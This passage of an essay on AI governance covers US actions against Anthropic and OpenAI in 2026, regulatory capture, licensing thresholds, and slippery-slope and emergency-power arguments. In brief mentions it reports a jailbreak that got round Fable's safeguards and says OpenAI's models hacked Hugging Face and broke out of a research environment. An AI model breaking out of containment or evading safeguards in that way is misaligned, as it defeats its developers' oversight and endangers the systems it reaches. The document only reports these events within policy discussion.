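This is close to what Patel feared from a vague standard. Congress passed the law with sabotage in mind, and judges using ordinary legal interpretation have now read it to cover a contract term the company had stated openly.

| Law | Whose actions can create the risk | Ruling | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
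| Defence procurement law, from a 2010 act | "An adversary" | Designation unlawful (August 27) | Court set the designation aside |
| Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 | "Any person" | Designation lawful (September 25) | Exclusion remains in force |

The difference in wording gave Anthropic a better argument in California, where the government had to treat an American company as an adversary. This suggests that careful drafting can restrain officials. But the two courts also disagreed about the facts and free speech, so nobody can say how much the wording affected the result.

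Both cases may continue. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) said the government would probably appeal against the California decision. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case there, and Clearinghouse still listed that case as ongoing in November. Samuel Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, since it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work.

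### The June order and the export controls

The Pentagon dispute was about what the government buys. In June the government also began to influence what everybody else could use.

In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. President Trump responded on June 2 with an executive order that set up a voluntary process for evaluating frontier models. As the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* notes, the order stated that it did not create any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

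Ten days later, the Commerce Department issued an order cutting off foreign users of two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. Juan Londoño (2026) explains in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, that the department used export controls, which applied to foreign nationals even if they lived in the United States. Anthropic found this so complicated to enforce that it shut the models down for everyone, including Americans.

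Fable came back some weeks later, after private talks between Anthropic and the White House. New guardrails restricted what it could do, and it handed requests to weaker models more often.

The case for acting quickly was stronger here than in the Pentagon dispute. A model that is good at finding and exploiting software flaws can do a lot of damage in a few days, and another company had reported a "jailbreak", a way of getting round Fable's safeguards. If officials had waited for a new law or a public consultation, the model might have been available for months before they could act. The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank critical of the administration, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that a different administration might have done something similar. The restriction also ended once the safeguards were stronger, as a temporary safety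 measure should.

The general danger was real too. A month later, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face. This makes it hard to dismiss the government's concern as a pretext, though it doesn't prove Fable was dangerous in June.

Londoño mainly objects to how the government reached its decision. Anthropic said it had already tested the model with officials, who had assured the company that the model was safe. The government then justified the controls with verbal evidence and no expert report. The public learned about the jailbreak only from the press. Nobody outside the talks knows which standard Fable failed in June or which one it met when it returned.

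That secrecy also makes it impossible to tell whether the controls were overreach, meaning that officials used a safety power beyond what the danger justified. If officials found a real weakness and Anthropic took a few weeks to fix it, outsiders would have seen a model disappear and return with tighter safeguards. They would have seen much the same thing if officials wanted to punish Anthropic and relented when it became more cooperative.

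### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI was due to release GPT-5.6 later that month. On June 26 it offered the model only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. The company said the government had asked for this. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned to launch the model openly. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to launch the model broadly.

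The Center for American Progress calls this de facto licensing, meaning that companies need official approval in practice although no law requires it. That description is accurate if OpenAI would have suffered for going ahead anyway. Nobody knows whether it would have, because OpenAI didn't try. Fear is a plausible explanation, since OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose two products and Altman seemed unhappy with the delay. But OpenAI may also have taken the security concern seriously, or wanted to stay on good terms with an important customer.

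Companies will usually accept a twelve-day delay without being ordered to, because a lawsuit would be a greater burden. Each request may be reasonable by itself, but if companies always agree, no court decides what the government is allowed to ask for.

The June order also called for a framework for developers of the most capable models. The administration reportedly finished it in early August but declined to publish it. There is a good argument for keeping some details secret, such as the exact tests for hacking ability, because attackers and companies could exploit them. It is much harder to think of a security reason for hiding who makes decisions, how long they may take or how a company can appeal.

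The Center for American Progress describes how a president could abuse secret rules on model releases. He might let the Republican National Committee use a new model before an election, as a "trusted partner", while excluding the Democrats. Or he might delay one company's model while approving a competitor's in which his family had invested. The think tank presents these as hypothetical and has no evidence that either has happened. Publishing the rules would give people a chance to notice such abuses.

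### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

A third kind of pressure came from consumer protection law. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation that began that summer. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported that the commission wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the commission demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

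The FTC used its existing authority over unfair or deceptive business practices. A company that promises customers a safe product and then has a serious incident is a fairly normal target for such an investigation. The FTC's demand for information was also much milder than an order to withdraw a model, and it did not single out Anthropic.

Even so, Anthropic said that the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models. An official could also stretch the word "deceptive", which would fit Patel's tariff example better than anything in procurement or export law. The investigation would be ordinary consumer protection if the FTC eventually asks the companies for accurate safety claims, but it would be the abuse Patel describes if the FTC makes demands about a model's political opinions.

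### Would a safety law have made things worse?

Patel thinks these events are a warning against giving the government more authority over AI. He wrote before the export controls, but the Pentagon had already threatened Anthropic with a law meant to keep Huawei components out of military equipment and another from the Korean War. If officials can do so much with laws that have nothing to do with AI, they could presumably do more with a law written for AI, the technology a government would most like to control. Old laws often fit AI poorly, which protects companies to some extent because it gives them grounds to challenge the government in court.

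Patel, Ball and Cato, who all draw this conclusion, supported briefs on Anthropic's side against the Pentagon in the D.C. Circuit. They distrust new powers because of how the government used the powers it already had.

The same events also support the opposite conclusion. The president had just signed an order disclaiming any licensing system, yet the government got two models off the market within ten days. Congress had set no criteria for releasing a model, so officials had none to violate. Londoño opposes an "FDA for AI", an agency that would approve models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines, because he expects it to be slow and political, but he thinks the improvised system might be worse. An agency set up by Congress would have to explain its decisions publicly, tie them to specific risks and give companies a way to appeal.

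The Center for American Progress wants Congress to write rules that would let a president temporarily restrict a dangerous model, with disclosure and judicial review. It is progressive and Cato is libertarian, but both think a law would restrain the government better than the lack of one. They disagree about how much power the law should grant. The Center for American Progress is particularly worried about President Trump and is willing to give his successors a real power to block models. Cato distrusts that power whoever holds it and would confine any law to significant risks.

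A good law could weaken each step of Patel's argument. It could define the danger in terms of measurable abilities, such as breaking into well-defended computer systems, so that criticism of tariffs would be plainly irrelevant. It could make a restriction lapse after a few weeks unless a court approved it, which would make restrictions easier to fight. It could also require officials to publish every request to delay a release, including requests that companies accepted voluntarily.

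None of this would help much if the old powers stayed as they are. An official who found the new procedure inconvenient could go back to export controls or procurement law, and Patel would then be right that Congress had only added to officials' powers. To prevent this, the Center for American Progress wants disclosure and judicial review to apply to any restriction on a model, regardless of which law officials use. Applying these safeguards to every restriction matters more than whether there is an AI law, and it would be worth doing even if Congress never created a licensing system.

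One year of American politics isn't enough to show which kind of law, if any, would have worked better, because no comparable country had a strong AI statute and the same president. Much of the conflict involved a single company that already had a bad relationship with the administration, and other officials might have used the same powers more carefully. A licensing agency might have resisted pressure from the White House, or carried out the president's wishes and documented its decisions better.

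The worst of Patel's examples also remain hypothetical. The administration had issued an order against "woke AI", which shows some interest in the content of models' output, but none of the 2026 events described here involved blocking a model because of political opinions in its output. These events are not examples of the slide claim either, since the government would have had its powers over procurement and exports even if nobody had proposed regulating AI risk.

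## Whether safety rules entrench the largest companies

Safety rules can give power to companies as well as to officials. Critics of regulation expect this to happen in two ways. Complying with a rule may cost a small company almost as much as a large one, which takes a larger share of the small company's budget. Officials also need expert advice to regulate a complicated technology, and many of the experts work for the leading companies, so those companies may end up controlling the regulator (regulatory capture). Either problem can occur without the other, since an agency that ignores the industry could still ruin startups with paperwork, and a captured agency might require almost nothing of any company.

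### What a fixed cost does to a small company

Suppose that a law requires every AI developer to pay for an independent safety audit, which costs $5 million a year whatever the developer's size. The price is invented, but any fixed cost works the same way:

| Developer's yearly revenue | Audit as a share of revenue | Time needed to earn the cost |
|---|---|---|
| $65 billion | 0.008% | 40 minutes |
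| $500 million | 1% | Under 4 days |
| $20 million | 25% | 3 months |

Kahn reports that in August 2026 Anthropic was earning at about the rate in the top row. The audit would barely affect Anthropic's finances, but it might bankrupt the company in the bottom row.

Waiting for approval could hurt small companies even more. Sacks predicts that an AI agency would create "long queues" of models waiting for tests. A large company can keep selling its older models while it waits, but a startup with one product and a few months' cash may not survive.

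The example exaggerates the problem at the frontier, though. A more capable model probably takes longer to audit, so the cost isn't completely fixed. More importantly, training already costs far more than the audit, so a developer that can spend $100 million on training a model can probably afford another $5 million.

The audit is a much bigger obstacle for a developer building a cheap model. Kapoor and Narayanan estimated in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023) that Falcon, then one of the most capable open models, could have cost less than $1 million to train. At that price, the audit would have cost five times as much as the model. Unless the law exempts developers well below the frontier, fixed costs therefore harm them most, even though they usually pose the least danger.

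Kahn accepts that restaurant chains cope with regulation more easily than family businesses, but points out that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. This is good evidence that regulation doesn't always destroy competition. It is less reassuring about frontier AI, which has so few competitors that losing even one or two would matter.

### The licensing proposal of 2023

Some of the early demand for AI licences came from AI companies. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* recounts that Sam Altman asked Congress in 2023 for an agency to license AI efforts "above a certain scale of capabilities", and that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, soon said something similar.

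That July, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) described how such a system might work. It proposed safety standards, duties to register and report, and some way of enforcing the standards. One option was to require a licence to release a frontier model widely. Developers might also need a licence to build a model, because thieves could steal it before its release, and to get that licence they might have to show that they could keep the weights secure. Anderljung and colleagues thought licensing was justified only for the most dangerous activities, and only if milder measures looked inadequate. They said it might be excessive for the models of 2023.

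Seven of the 24 authors listed an affiliation with OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, which made critics suspicious.

Howard attacked the proposal within days. He argued that a company with the full model can use it for anything, including building its next model, while everybody else gets a restricted service. The leaders would therefore pull further ahead, and a challenger would need permission to catch up. The board that grants it might become the most powerful group in the world. Howard would rather regulate risky uses and require disclosure when somebody connects AI to sensitive infrastructure.

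Howard's argument about full access is strong, but it doesn't depend much on licences. He says Google benefits from its enormous stock of data and its own chips and data centres, all of which it would have anyway. He also claims that developing a model can't be harmful, since a model does nothing until somebody uses it. The Hugging Face incident is a problem for this claim, because OpenAI's models broke out of a research environment. Running a model in a test is arguably a kind of use, but a law about what customers do with AI would not have covered it.

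The blogger Brian Chau was harsher. In From the New World's *No One Disagrees That AI Safety Requires Totalitarianism*, he accused the paper of calling for the kind of capture "most convenient to OpenAI, Deepmind, and other large players". He even thought the paper openly favoured capture, when in fact it lists capture among the dangers. Still, he called the proposal a competent plan that really would put AI companies under government control, and he preferred it to rules aimed at what ordinary users write.

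Chau also worried about the reverse of capture, where the state takes control of the companies and makes them censor people. So far, events in the United States look more like this than like capture by Anthropic. Sacks accuses Anthropic of manipulating the administration, but the administration punished the company.

Kapoor and Narayanan objected that licensing would be unenforceable, a point they repeated later in *AI as Normal Technology*. They thought it would help for a few years at most and would increase concentration, because only a handful of companies could legally build the best models. Thousands of apps would then share the same security flaws, and a job applicant might be rejected by every employer that used the same model. Those few companies would also have great influence over what people may say to a chatbot and what it tells them. Kapoor and Narayanan regarded the lobbying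 for licences as regulatory capture in itself.

The two objections are in some tension, since a rule that nobody can enforce won't keep many competitors out. Both can be true if honest startups obey the rule while criminals and foreign governments ignore it. That would be a particularly bad outcome, because the law would burden the people who pose the least danger. It is most likely if the licence covers cheap models that anyone can train in secret, and least likely if it covers only models that need a huge data centre.

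Anderljung and colleagues had already conceded much of this. They wrote that licensing could centralise power in the companies that held licences, that regulation can strengthen established companies, and that narrow political interests or authoritarian governments might abuse the power to block models. They wanted governments to subsidise compliance for small organisations, act against abuses of market dominance, and support wide access to useful, low-risk AI. These suggestions are sensible, but the paper did not settle who would carry them out or even where the new authority should sit, and a legislature could easily adopt licensing without the subsidies.

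### Evidence from European privacy law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives some idea of what happens to competition after a demanding new law. It took effect on May 25, 2018 and limits what companies may do with personal data. *Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) examines its effect on the companies that supply websites with advertising, video hosting, visitor statistics and similar services.

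The researchers chose more than 27,000 leading websites from the EU, the United States, Canada and elsewhere. Throughout 2018, they visited these sites with software that appeared to be a user in France and recorded which suppliers each site used. Their initial data included more than 375,000 links between websites and suppliers.

One week after the law took effect, websites had cut their use of suppliers by 15%. They were more likely to keep the biggest ones, mainly those belonging to Google and Facebook, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17%. In advertising, the number of links between websites and suppliers fell by 24% and concentration rose by about 25%.

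By the end of the year, both overall figures had returned to their earlier levels, although advertising was still about 6% more concentrated. Regulators issued no fines in this industry until late 2020, so websites may have stopped worrying about them. Johnson and colleagues had no clean comparison group, and supplier use had been growing for years, so they trust the sudden change around the deadline more than the December figures. They didn't measure prices, so the study doesn't show whether websites paid more as a result.

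The small suppliers lost business, but not necessarily because they couldn't afford lawyers. Websites chose which suppliers to keep, and may have thought a big one offered a better product or less legal risk. Requests for users' consent didn't explain the increase.

This result doesn't transfer well to frontier developers. The web had many small suppliers that regulation could drive out, whereas the cost of training already keeps nearly everyone out of frontier AI. Privacy law also restricted data that these suppliers needed, and a safety test wouldn't similarly restrict something a small AI company needs.

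It applies better to the much larger market of hospitals, banks and other businesses choosing a model. A bank might prefer a model that has passed an official test, even if the law exempts smaller developers from testing. An exempt developer would then save $5 million but lose some customers. Letting exempt companies take the test voluntarily, at public expense, would help.

Johnson and colleagues also found that websites with few European visitors cut more suppliers than websites with many. The researchers suspect this was because fines could reach 4% of a company's worldwide revenue, even if it earned hardly anything in Europe. An AI law with similar penalties might lead a young company to stay out of a small market altogether, leaving it to the largest companies.

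### How often industries capture their regulators

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of regulatory capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries generally obtain regulation for their own benefit, because a few companies that each stand to gain a lot will organise, while millions of customers who each lose a little won't. One of his examples was the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the 1930s, which tended to be stricter where trucks competed more directly with railways.

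Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), think people diagnose capture too easily. They want evidence that the industry deliberately moved policy away from the public interest, not just that a rule happens to benefit a company. They also distinguish capture that makes a regulation worse than having none from capture that only makes a useful regulation less useful. Neither Stigler nor Carpenter and Moss estimate how often capture happens, and an estimate would be very hard to produce because people disagree about what an uncaptured agency would have done.

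Stigler's conditions fit AI quite well. A handful of companies have an enormous amount at stake, and they know far more about their models than any official does. Anderljung and colleagues name this gap in expertise as a cause of capture. Their remedies include hiring independent experts, consulting many groups, rotating officials between posts, and making former regulators wait before taking industry jobs. These would probably help, but an agency that can't match AI salaries will struggle to hire independent experts.

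On the other hand, AI companies don't lobby as a single bloc. In November 2025 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, dismissed Anthropic's warning about an AI-powered cyberattack as an attempt to get lawmakers to restrict open-source models. "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture," he wrote, according to Fortune (2025). Meta published open models, so it had its own reasons to oppose restrictions. Such rivalry makes it harder for one company to mislead a regulator unchallenged, though it does little for people whose interests no company represents.

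The newsletter mtslive gives New York taxis as an extreme case of regulatory capture. The city limited the number of taxi licences, and owners could sell them or leave them to their children. An AI licence wouldn't work like this if any company that passed a test could have one, but it might if officials limited the number of licences or wrote the test around the leading companies' methods.

The second danger is more realistic, because nobody is sure what a test for frontier AI should contain. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) lists reasons why drug-style approval fits frontier AI badly, including that the product is hard to define and the risks are deeply uncertain. A regulator facing these problems may well borrow its definitions from the companies.

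### Rules for large developers only

The simplest way to protect small companies is to exempt them. California's SB 53 applies its main duties only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The choice of threshold matters because a bad one soon covers the wrong companies.

A fixed compute threshold will cover smaller companies as hardware gets cheaper. If the price of computing falls by 30% a year, a training run that costs $100 million today will cost about $24 million in four years, but the law will still treat the company that pays for it as a frontier developer. Critics raised this problem with SB 1047, a 2024 California bill covering models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Legislators responded by adding a second condition, that the computing had to cost at least $100 million, but the governor vetoed the bill.

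Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would regulate large developers as organisations instead of regulating individual models. Their sample rule covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They expect five to ten American companies to be at the frontier. A list of the largest spenders changes more slowly than a list of dangerous models, so legislators would need to update it less often.

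Banks and insurers already face rules that depend partly on their size. The approach also covers risks that have little to do with any one model, such as a company failing to protect a secret training method or to notice a saboteur on its staff. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't say how strict the duties should be, and their trigger would work equally well for a mild disclosure law or a severe licensing regime.

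A threshold can still hurt a fast-growing company. If the threshold were $500 million in revenue, a company with $499 million in revenue would pay nothing for the imaginary audit, while one with $501 million would pay $5 million. At a profit margin of 2%, that is about half the larger company's profit. A company near the threshold might stop growing for a while or sell itself to a larger company, which would increase the concentration that the exemption was supposed to prevent.

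A company can also grow too fast to prepare for the rules. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose more than sevenfold between the end of 2025 and August 2026. At that rate, a company starting at $100 million would pass $500 million in about six months, possibly before hiring anyone to handle compliance.

A spending threshold can cover startups that a revenue threshold would miss. A startup that raises $2 billion and spends half of it on research in its first year would have the same duties as Google, even if it had no customers. That is reasonable if it is training a dangerous model, but a startup without customers has no sales revenue to pay for compliance.

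Legislators could make the increase in burden more gradual by phasing in the duties or by charging in proportion to revenue. A levy of 0.1% of revenue to fund public audits would cost a company earning $65 billion about $65 million, while a company earning $500 million would pay $500,000. Phasing in the paperwork seems fairly safe, but phasing in tests for biological or cyber risks is harder to defend because a company's first frontier model can be as dangerous as its later ones.

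### Baker and Amodei

In August 2026 the argument about capture became a public quarrel over Anthropic's motives. Benzinga's *Anthropic Left as the Only Private Company in the World?* reports a secondhand claim by Gavin Baker, chief investment officer of Atreides Management, on the *All-In* podcast, which Sacks co-hosts. Baker said that "multiple people I trust" had told him Amodei said Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world.

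Anthropic denied this. Sholto Douglas, one of its researchers, replied that the company's greatest fear was economic concentration of power, according to TechFeed. Baker thanked him for "setting the record straight", but said that serious people in Silicon Valley had believed the story because it matched Amodei's public messaging.

Baker argues for distributing AI widely because trusting people with absolute power to look after everyone else has rarely worked well. This argument doesn't depend on the rumour. Someone who trusts both Anthropic and the current regulator could still agree with him, since worse people may later run either of them.

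Amodei replied on August 15 that AI concentrates power for reasons unrelated to regulation. Models improve as developers spend more on computing, so the advantage goes to the companies that can spend the most. Publishing model weights helps a little but mostly shifts power towards the owners of chips, who are largely the same companies. He thinks people like Baker underrate fair institutions, which at their best "vest power in ideas rather than people".

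He also said that Anthropic supported SB 53 with its exemption, had objected that the threshold in SB 1047 was too low, and wants stricter tests for frontier models than for weaker ones. He mentioned signing "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter that asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Willison, 2026). In Anthropic's preferred version, development of the best models would slow while everybody else was free to catch up.

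Both sides have money at stake. Kahn reports that investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May and that it was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it would benefit from looking responsible and from anything that held back its rivals. Baker and Sacks, as technology investors, may gain from light regulation. Some people who aren't investors also distrust the big companies. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, calls Trump a fool for saying that no regulation is needed, but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

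Anthropic has asked for laws that exempt small competitors, which counts against Sacks's account because it would be an odd request from a company simply trying to eliminate them. But a startup with $50 million in revenue is no threat to Anthropic, so it loses almost nothing if such companies are exempt. The rivals that matter are just behind Anthropic, and they would face the strict tests as soon as they caught up. Amodei also supports testing open-weight models when they get close to the frontier. Rules that slowed only the leaders would be a real sacrifice for Anthropic, and governments could judge its sincerity partly by whether it still supports such rules once the details are settled.

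Amodei's claim about institutions is right but incomplete. A published test that any company can take and appeal against gives a newcomer more protection than a private conversation between officials and the market leader. Whether an AI regulator would work like that depends on who funds and staffs it. Amodei likes a proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for a body like FINRA, the private, broker-funded organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision. Such a body could probably afford experts that a government agency can't, but it would depend on AI companies for its money. *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) describes the second part of Amodei's post, where he says that ordinary people don't trust companies, governments or the tech industry. They would have little reason to trust a regulator that AI companies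 paid for, unless outsiders could see its tests and overrule its decisions.

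## Whether limited controls grow and emergency powers persist

A law that exempts small companies and ordinary users may still lead to a later law that restricts both. People who make this slippery slope argument often don't explain how the first law would lead to the second.

### How one step makes the next likelier

In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), the law professor Eugene Volokh defines a slippery slope as any situation where decision A, which you may find appealing, makes it materially more likely that other people will bring about decision B, which you oppose. Because other people will decide where to stop, the risk remains even if a sensible person can easily tell A from B. For example, a voter who wants only a registry of AI chips has to guess what everybody else will want once the registry exists.

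Volokh's main example is the fear that gun registration leads to confiscation. He lists six ways this could happen and finds only two fairly plausible, both of which make confiscation easier. The police would know which homes to search, and the register might give them legal grounds for a warrant. Some confiscation followed registration in England, New York City and Australia, although he says nobody can be sure that registration helped cause it.

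A chip registry has much the same effect on costs, because a government without one must find AI chips before it can control them. Volokh illustrates the politics with an imaginary vote on street cameras, and his numbers also work for chips. Suppose that 20% of voters oppose any registry, 20% want a registry but no monitoring of what the chips do, and 60% want both. Suppose also that 30% of the people in the last two groups vote against anything new because of the cost.

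| Proposal | Votes in favour |
|---|---|
| Monitoring straight away | 42% |
| A registry only | 56% |
| Monitoring, if a registry exists and monitoring costs nothing extra | 60% |

The people who wanted only a registry have helped to bring about the thing they opposed, even though nobody's opinion of monitoring has changed.

The last row is realistic for cameras, since recording for longer is cheap once they are installed. It is much less realistic for chips, because officials can use a registry to find them, but the taps and secure facilities needed to check their use would still be expensive. If only a third of the people who objected to the cost drop their objection, monitoring gets 48%. More than 70% of them would have to drop it for monitoring to reach 55%, which Volokh uses as a hurdle elsewhere in the article. So a registry makes it a lot cheaper to confiscate chips or limit how many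 somebody may own, but only a little cheaper to monitor what people do with them.

A rule can also grow stricter because people ignore it. In another of Volokh's examples, a marijuana ban needs 55% of the vote to pass. Half the voters would support a strictly enforced ban, and 60% would support a lightly enforced one. Once the light ban passes and people ignore it, 20% of voters who never wanted a ban start to favour strict enforcement, because they dislike seeing a law flouted more than they dislike this law. Another 10%, who liked the light version best, withdraw their support. Strict enforcement now gets 60%, while repeal would get only 50%. A chip registry that smugglers evaded on a large scale could provoke the same reaction.

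The law also changes what people think is acceptable. Most voters have no time to study every question, so they reasonably treat legality as some evidence that something is right. Volokh expects this effect to be stronger when few people have firm opinions and the subject looks like a matter for experts, which describes AI chips fairly well. People may also forget why a law was passed. Congress might create a registry to stop smuggling to China, and ten years later an official might cite it as proof that owning a lot of computing power is a privilege.

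Finally, a law can change who has political power. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Types of Political Power Slippery Slopes* gives changes to voting rules as the obvious case. In the gun example, tiresome paperwork leads fewer people to buy guns, so fewer voters have a reason to oppose a ban. If a chip registry led universities and small firms to rent computing from cloud companies instead of owning chips, the remaining owners would be large firms, which might tolerate further rules. This seems unlikely if the registry covers only big clusters, because hardly any small owners would have to register.

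The claim that registering chips leads to tyranny can be checked only if it includes a mechanism, such as a registry making confiscation easier. Other people can then work out how much easier, and legislators can leave out the information that a later government would need. The claim also has to be about likelihood. *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, a law article on slippery slopes, treats one step as making another more likely, but not inevitable or even necessarily very likely.

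Volokh adds that a first step sometimes makes the next one less likely. A chip registry that let officials trace a smuggled shipment within a week might remove the best argument for monitoring everybody. He also thinks that firm limits on the next step can make people more willing to accept the first. Gun owners with a constitutional right to their guns have less to fear from registration. Chip owners have much weaker protection. Montana passed a law protecting a "right to compute" in 2025, but a state law doesn't bind Congress.

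### The ratchet effect

Volokh writes mostly about ordinary politics, while the economic historian Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that governments grow mainly during crises. In Econlib's summary, the US government added taxes, spending and regulatory powers during the First World War, the Great Depression and the Second World War, and afterwards gave up much of this but never all of it. This pattern is called the ratchet effect. For example, employers still deduct federal income tax from wages under a system that Congress introduced in 1943 to help pay for the war.

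The Independent Institute, which published the book, says the US government was three to six times as large in the 1980s as in 1900 by the usual measures. But it could have grown for other reasons. Econlib (2014) quotes the economist Tyler Cowen's objection that Sweden avoided both world wars and had a fairly mild depression, yet has one of the largest governments in the developed world. Many Western governments were also growing well before 1914.

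Durevall and Henrekson (2010), in *The Futile Quest for a Grand Explanation of Long-run Government Expenditure*, tested whether a ratchet drives growth in government spending, using Swedish and British data going back to the early nineteenth century. If it does, the government's share of the economy should rise more in bad years than it falls in good ones. They found some sign of this between the world wars, but it looked like a short-run effect. The imbalance was stronger in Britain after 1948, but it came from spending that grew quickly in good years, which isn't what the theory predicts. They concluded that the ratchet effect is not a general cause of spending growth. Government spending in Sweden fell from 60% of GDP in 1980 to 54.3% in 2006.

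This is strong evidence against the ratchet as a general law of public spending, but much weaker evidence about government powers. Higgs has always insisted that a government's scope and authority matter as well as its budget. A rule that lets one official block every new AI model would cost almost nothing, so it would barely appear in Durevall and Henrekson's data.

### What studies of emergencies have found

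Research on states of emergency gives more direct evidence about government powers. About nine in ten national constitutions contain emergency provisions, which usually shift power to the executive and let it restrict some rights.

In *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022) identified 115 of the 853 emergency declarations they collected, or 13%, as unlawful. Autocratic governments were more likely than democratic ones to break their own constitutions. Emergencies were also more likely to be unconstitutional where a second chamber of parliament had to approve them, so adding approvals may not always reduce abuse. Perhaps a government facing a harder procedure is more tempted to skip it. The 13% excludes any abuse that a permissive constitution made lawful.

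The pandemic reversed the pattern. In *Covid and the Constitution*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026) found that unlawful emergencies during the pandemic were substantially more likely among democracies. The risk was also higher in countries with better rule of law, and in countries with more permissive emergency provisions. The last finding doesn't fit very well with the idea that countries with better rule of law were at higher risk because they have stricter laws, and so more laws to break. A good constitutional record does not seem to guarantee that a government will behave well in an unfamiliar crisis.

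In *Autocratization by Decree*, Lührmann and Rooney (2020) followed 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. This is a relative increase, so if the risk in a normal year were 4%, it would be 7% in an emergency. An earlier version of the study, *When Democracy has a Fever* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2019), put the figure at 59%, so the size of the effect depends on how they analysed the data.

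A state of emergency can be a symptom of democratic decline and can also make it worse, because leaders who already want to weaken democracy have an obvious reason to declare one. The Israel Democracy Institute's comparison of countries describes a similar case in India, where the government used emergency measures and a constitutional change in 2018–2019 to revoke the autonomy of Jammu and Kashmir. It also relied heavily on ordinary presidential orders. Emergency powers probably do some damage of their own, but a correlation of 75% doesn't show how much of the decline would have happened without them.

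The American record is better evidence that emergencies last. Little recounts on the History Channel's website that in 1973 a Senate committee found four national emergencies still in force, including the banking emergency Franklin Roosevelt declared in 1933. Congress ended all four with the National Emergencies Act of 1976. Fortune (2019) reported that by January 2019 presidents had declared another 58 emergencies since 1979, and 31 of those were still in effect.

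The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 33 emergencies that presidents declared between November 1979 and the proclamation that followed the attacks of September 11, 2001. By June 2026, 23 of these had ended and presidents were still renewing nine. No president seems to have ended or renewed the remaining one, from 1980.

Some of the endings are less impressive than they look. Presidents declared emergencies six times between 1983 and 2001 to keep export controls in force, in several cases because the underlying law had lapsed. Congress passed a new export control law in 2018, but the president still renewed the last of these emergencies in August 2025. A power that lasts isn't necessarily overreach, though. Most of the nine surviving emergencies are the basis for sanctions on foreign targets, such as drug traffickers, and have little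 effect on most Americans.

*Permanent Emergency*, an essay on constitutional design, argues that emergencies persist because of an "exit problem", in which constitutions set out who may declare an emergency and how, but include much less about how it ends. US presidents also differ in how readily they declare emergencies. Lawfare calculated that President Trump was on pace in his second term to issue six and a half times as many emergency orders as in an average presidential term this century, excluding orders based on the main sanctions law.

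### Powers that grew and powers that stayed narrow

The best-known American example of a limited power growing is the collection of phone records. The Patriot Act of 2001 let investigators demand records "relevant" to an investigation. As *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* recounts, the National Security Agency used this power to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, on the theory that all of them were relevant because some might prove useful. A secret court approved the programme, which ran for years before Edward Snowden revealed it in 2013.

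Two of Volokh's mechanisms appear here. Computers had made it cheap to store the records. The law had also shaped attitudes since 1979, when the Supreme Court allowed police to obtain a suspect's dialled numbers without a warrant. Volokh noted in 2003 that people had come to accept this as proper largely because it was legal. The secret court later relied on the same decision to approve collecting the records of people not suspected of anything.

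Congress and the courts eventually reversed this expansion of surveillance, but it took a leak to start the process. In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the Patriot Act had never authorised the programme, and in June Congress ended bulk collection under that law. Phone companies then kept the records, and the government had to request those for particular numbers. The NSA gave up this reduced system in 2019, and the legal provision behind it lapsed in 2020.

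American nuclear regulation is a better example of persistence than of growth. It began in 1946 with a government monopoly and sweeping secrecy, not with modest controls that later expanded. In 1954 Congress let private companies own reactors under licence. The licensing and the special category of nuclear secrets have both lasted for more than seventy years. But the regulation is still limited to nuclear materials and technology, and does not cover coal-fired power stations or the study of chemistry.

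International inspection hasn't produced a world government either. The International Atomic Energy Agency began work in 1957 and now inspects nuclear material in most of the world's countries. Its powers grew because inspectors discovered in 1991 that Iraq had hidden a nuclear weapons programme. An agreement drawn up in 1997 gives inspectors access to more places, but each country decides whether to accept it, and Iran stopped applying it in 2021.

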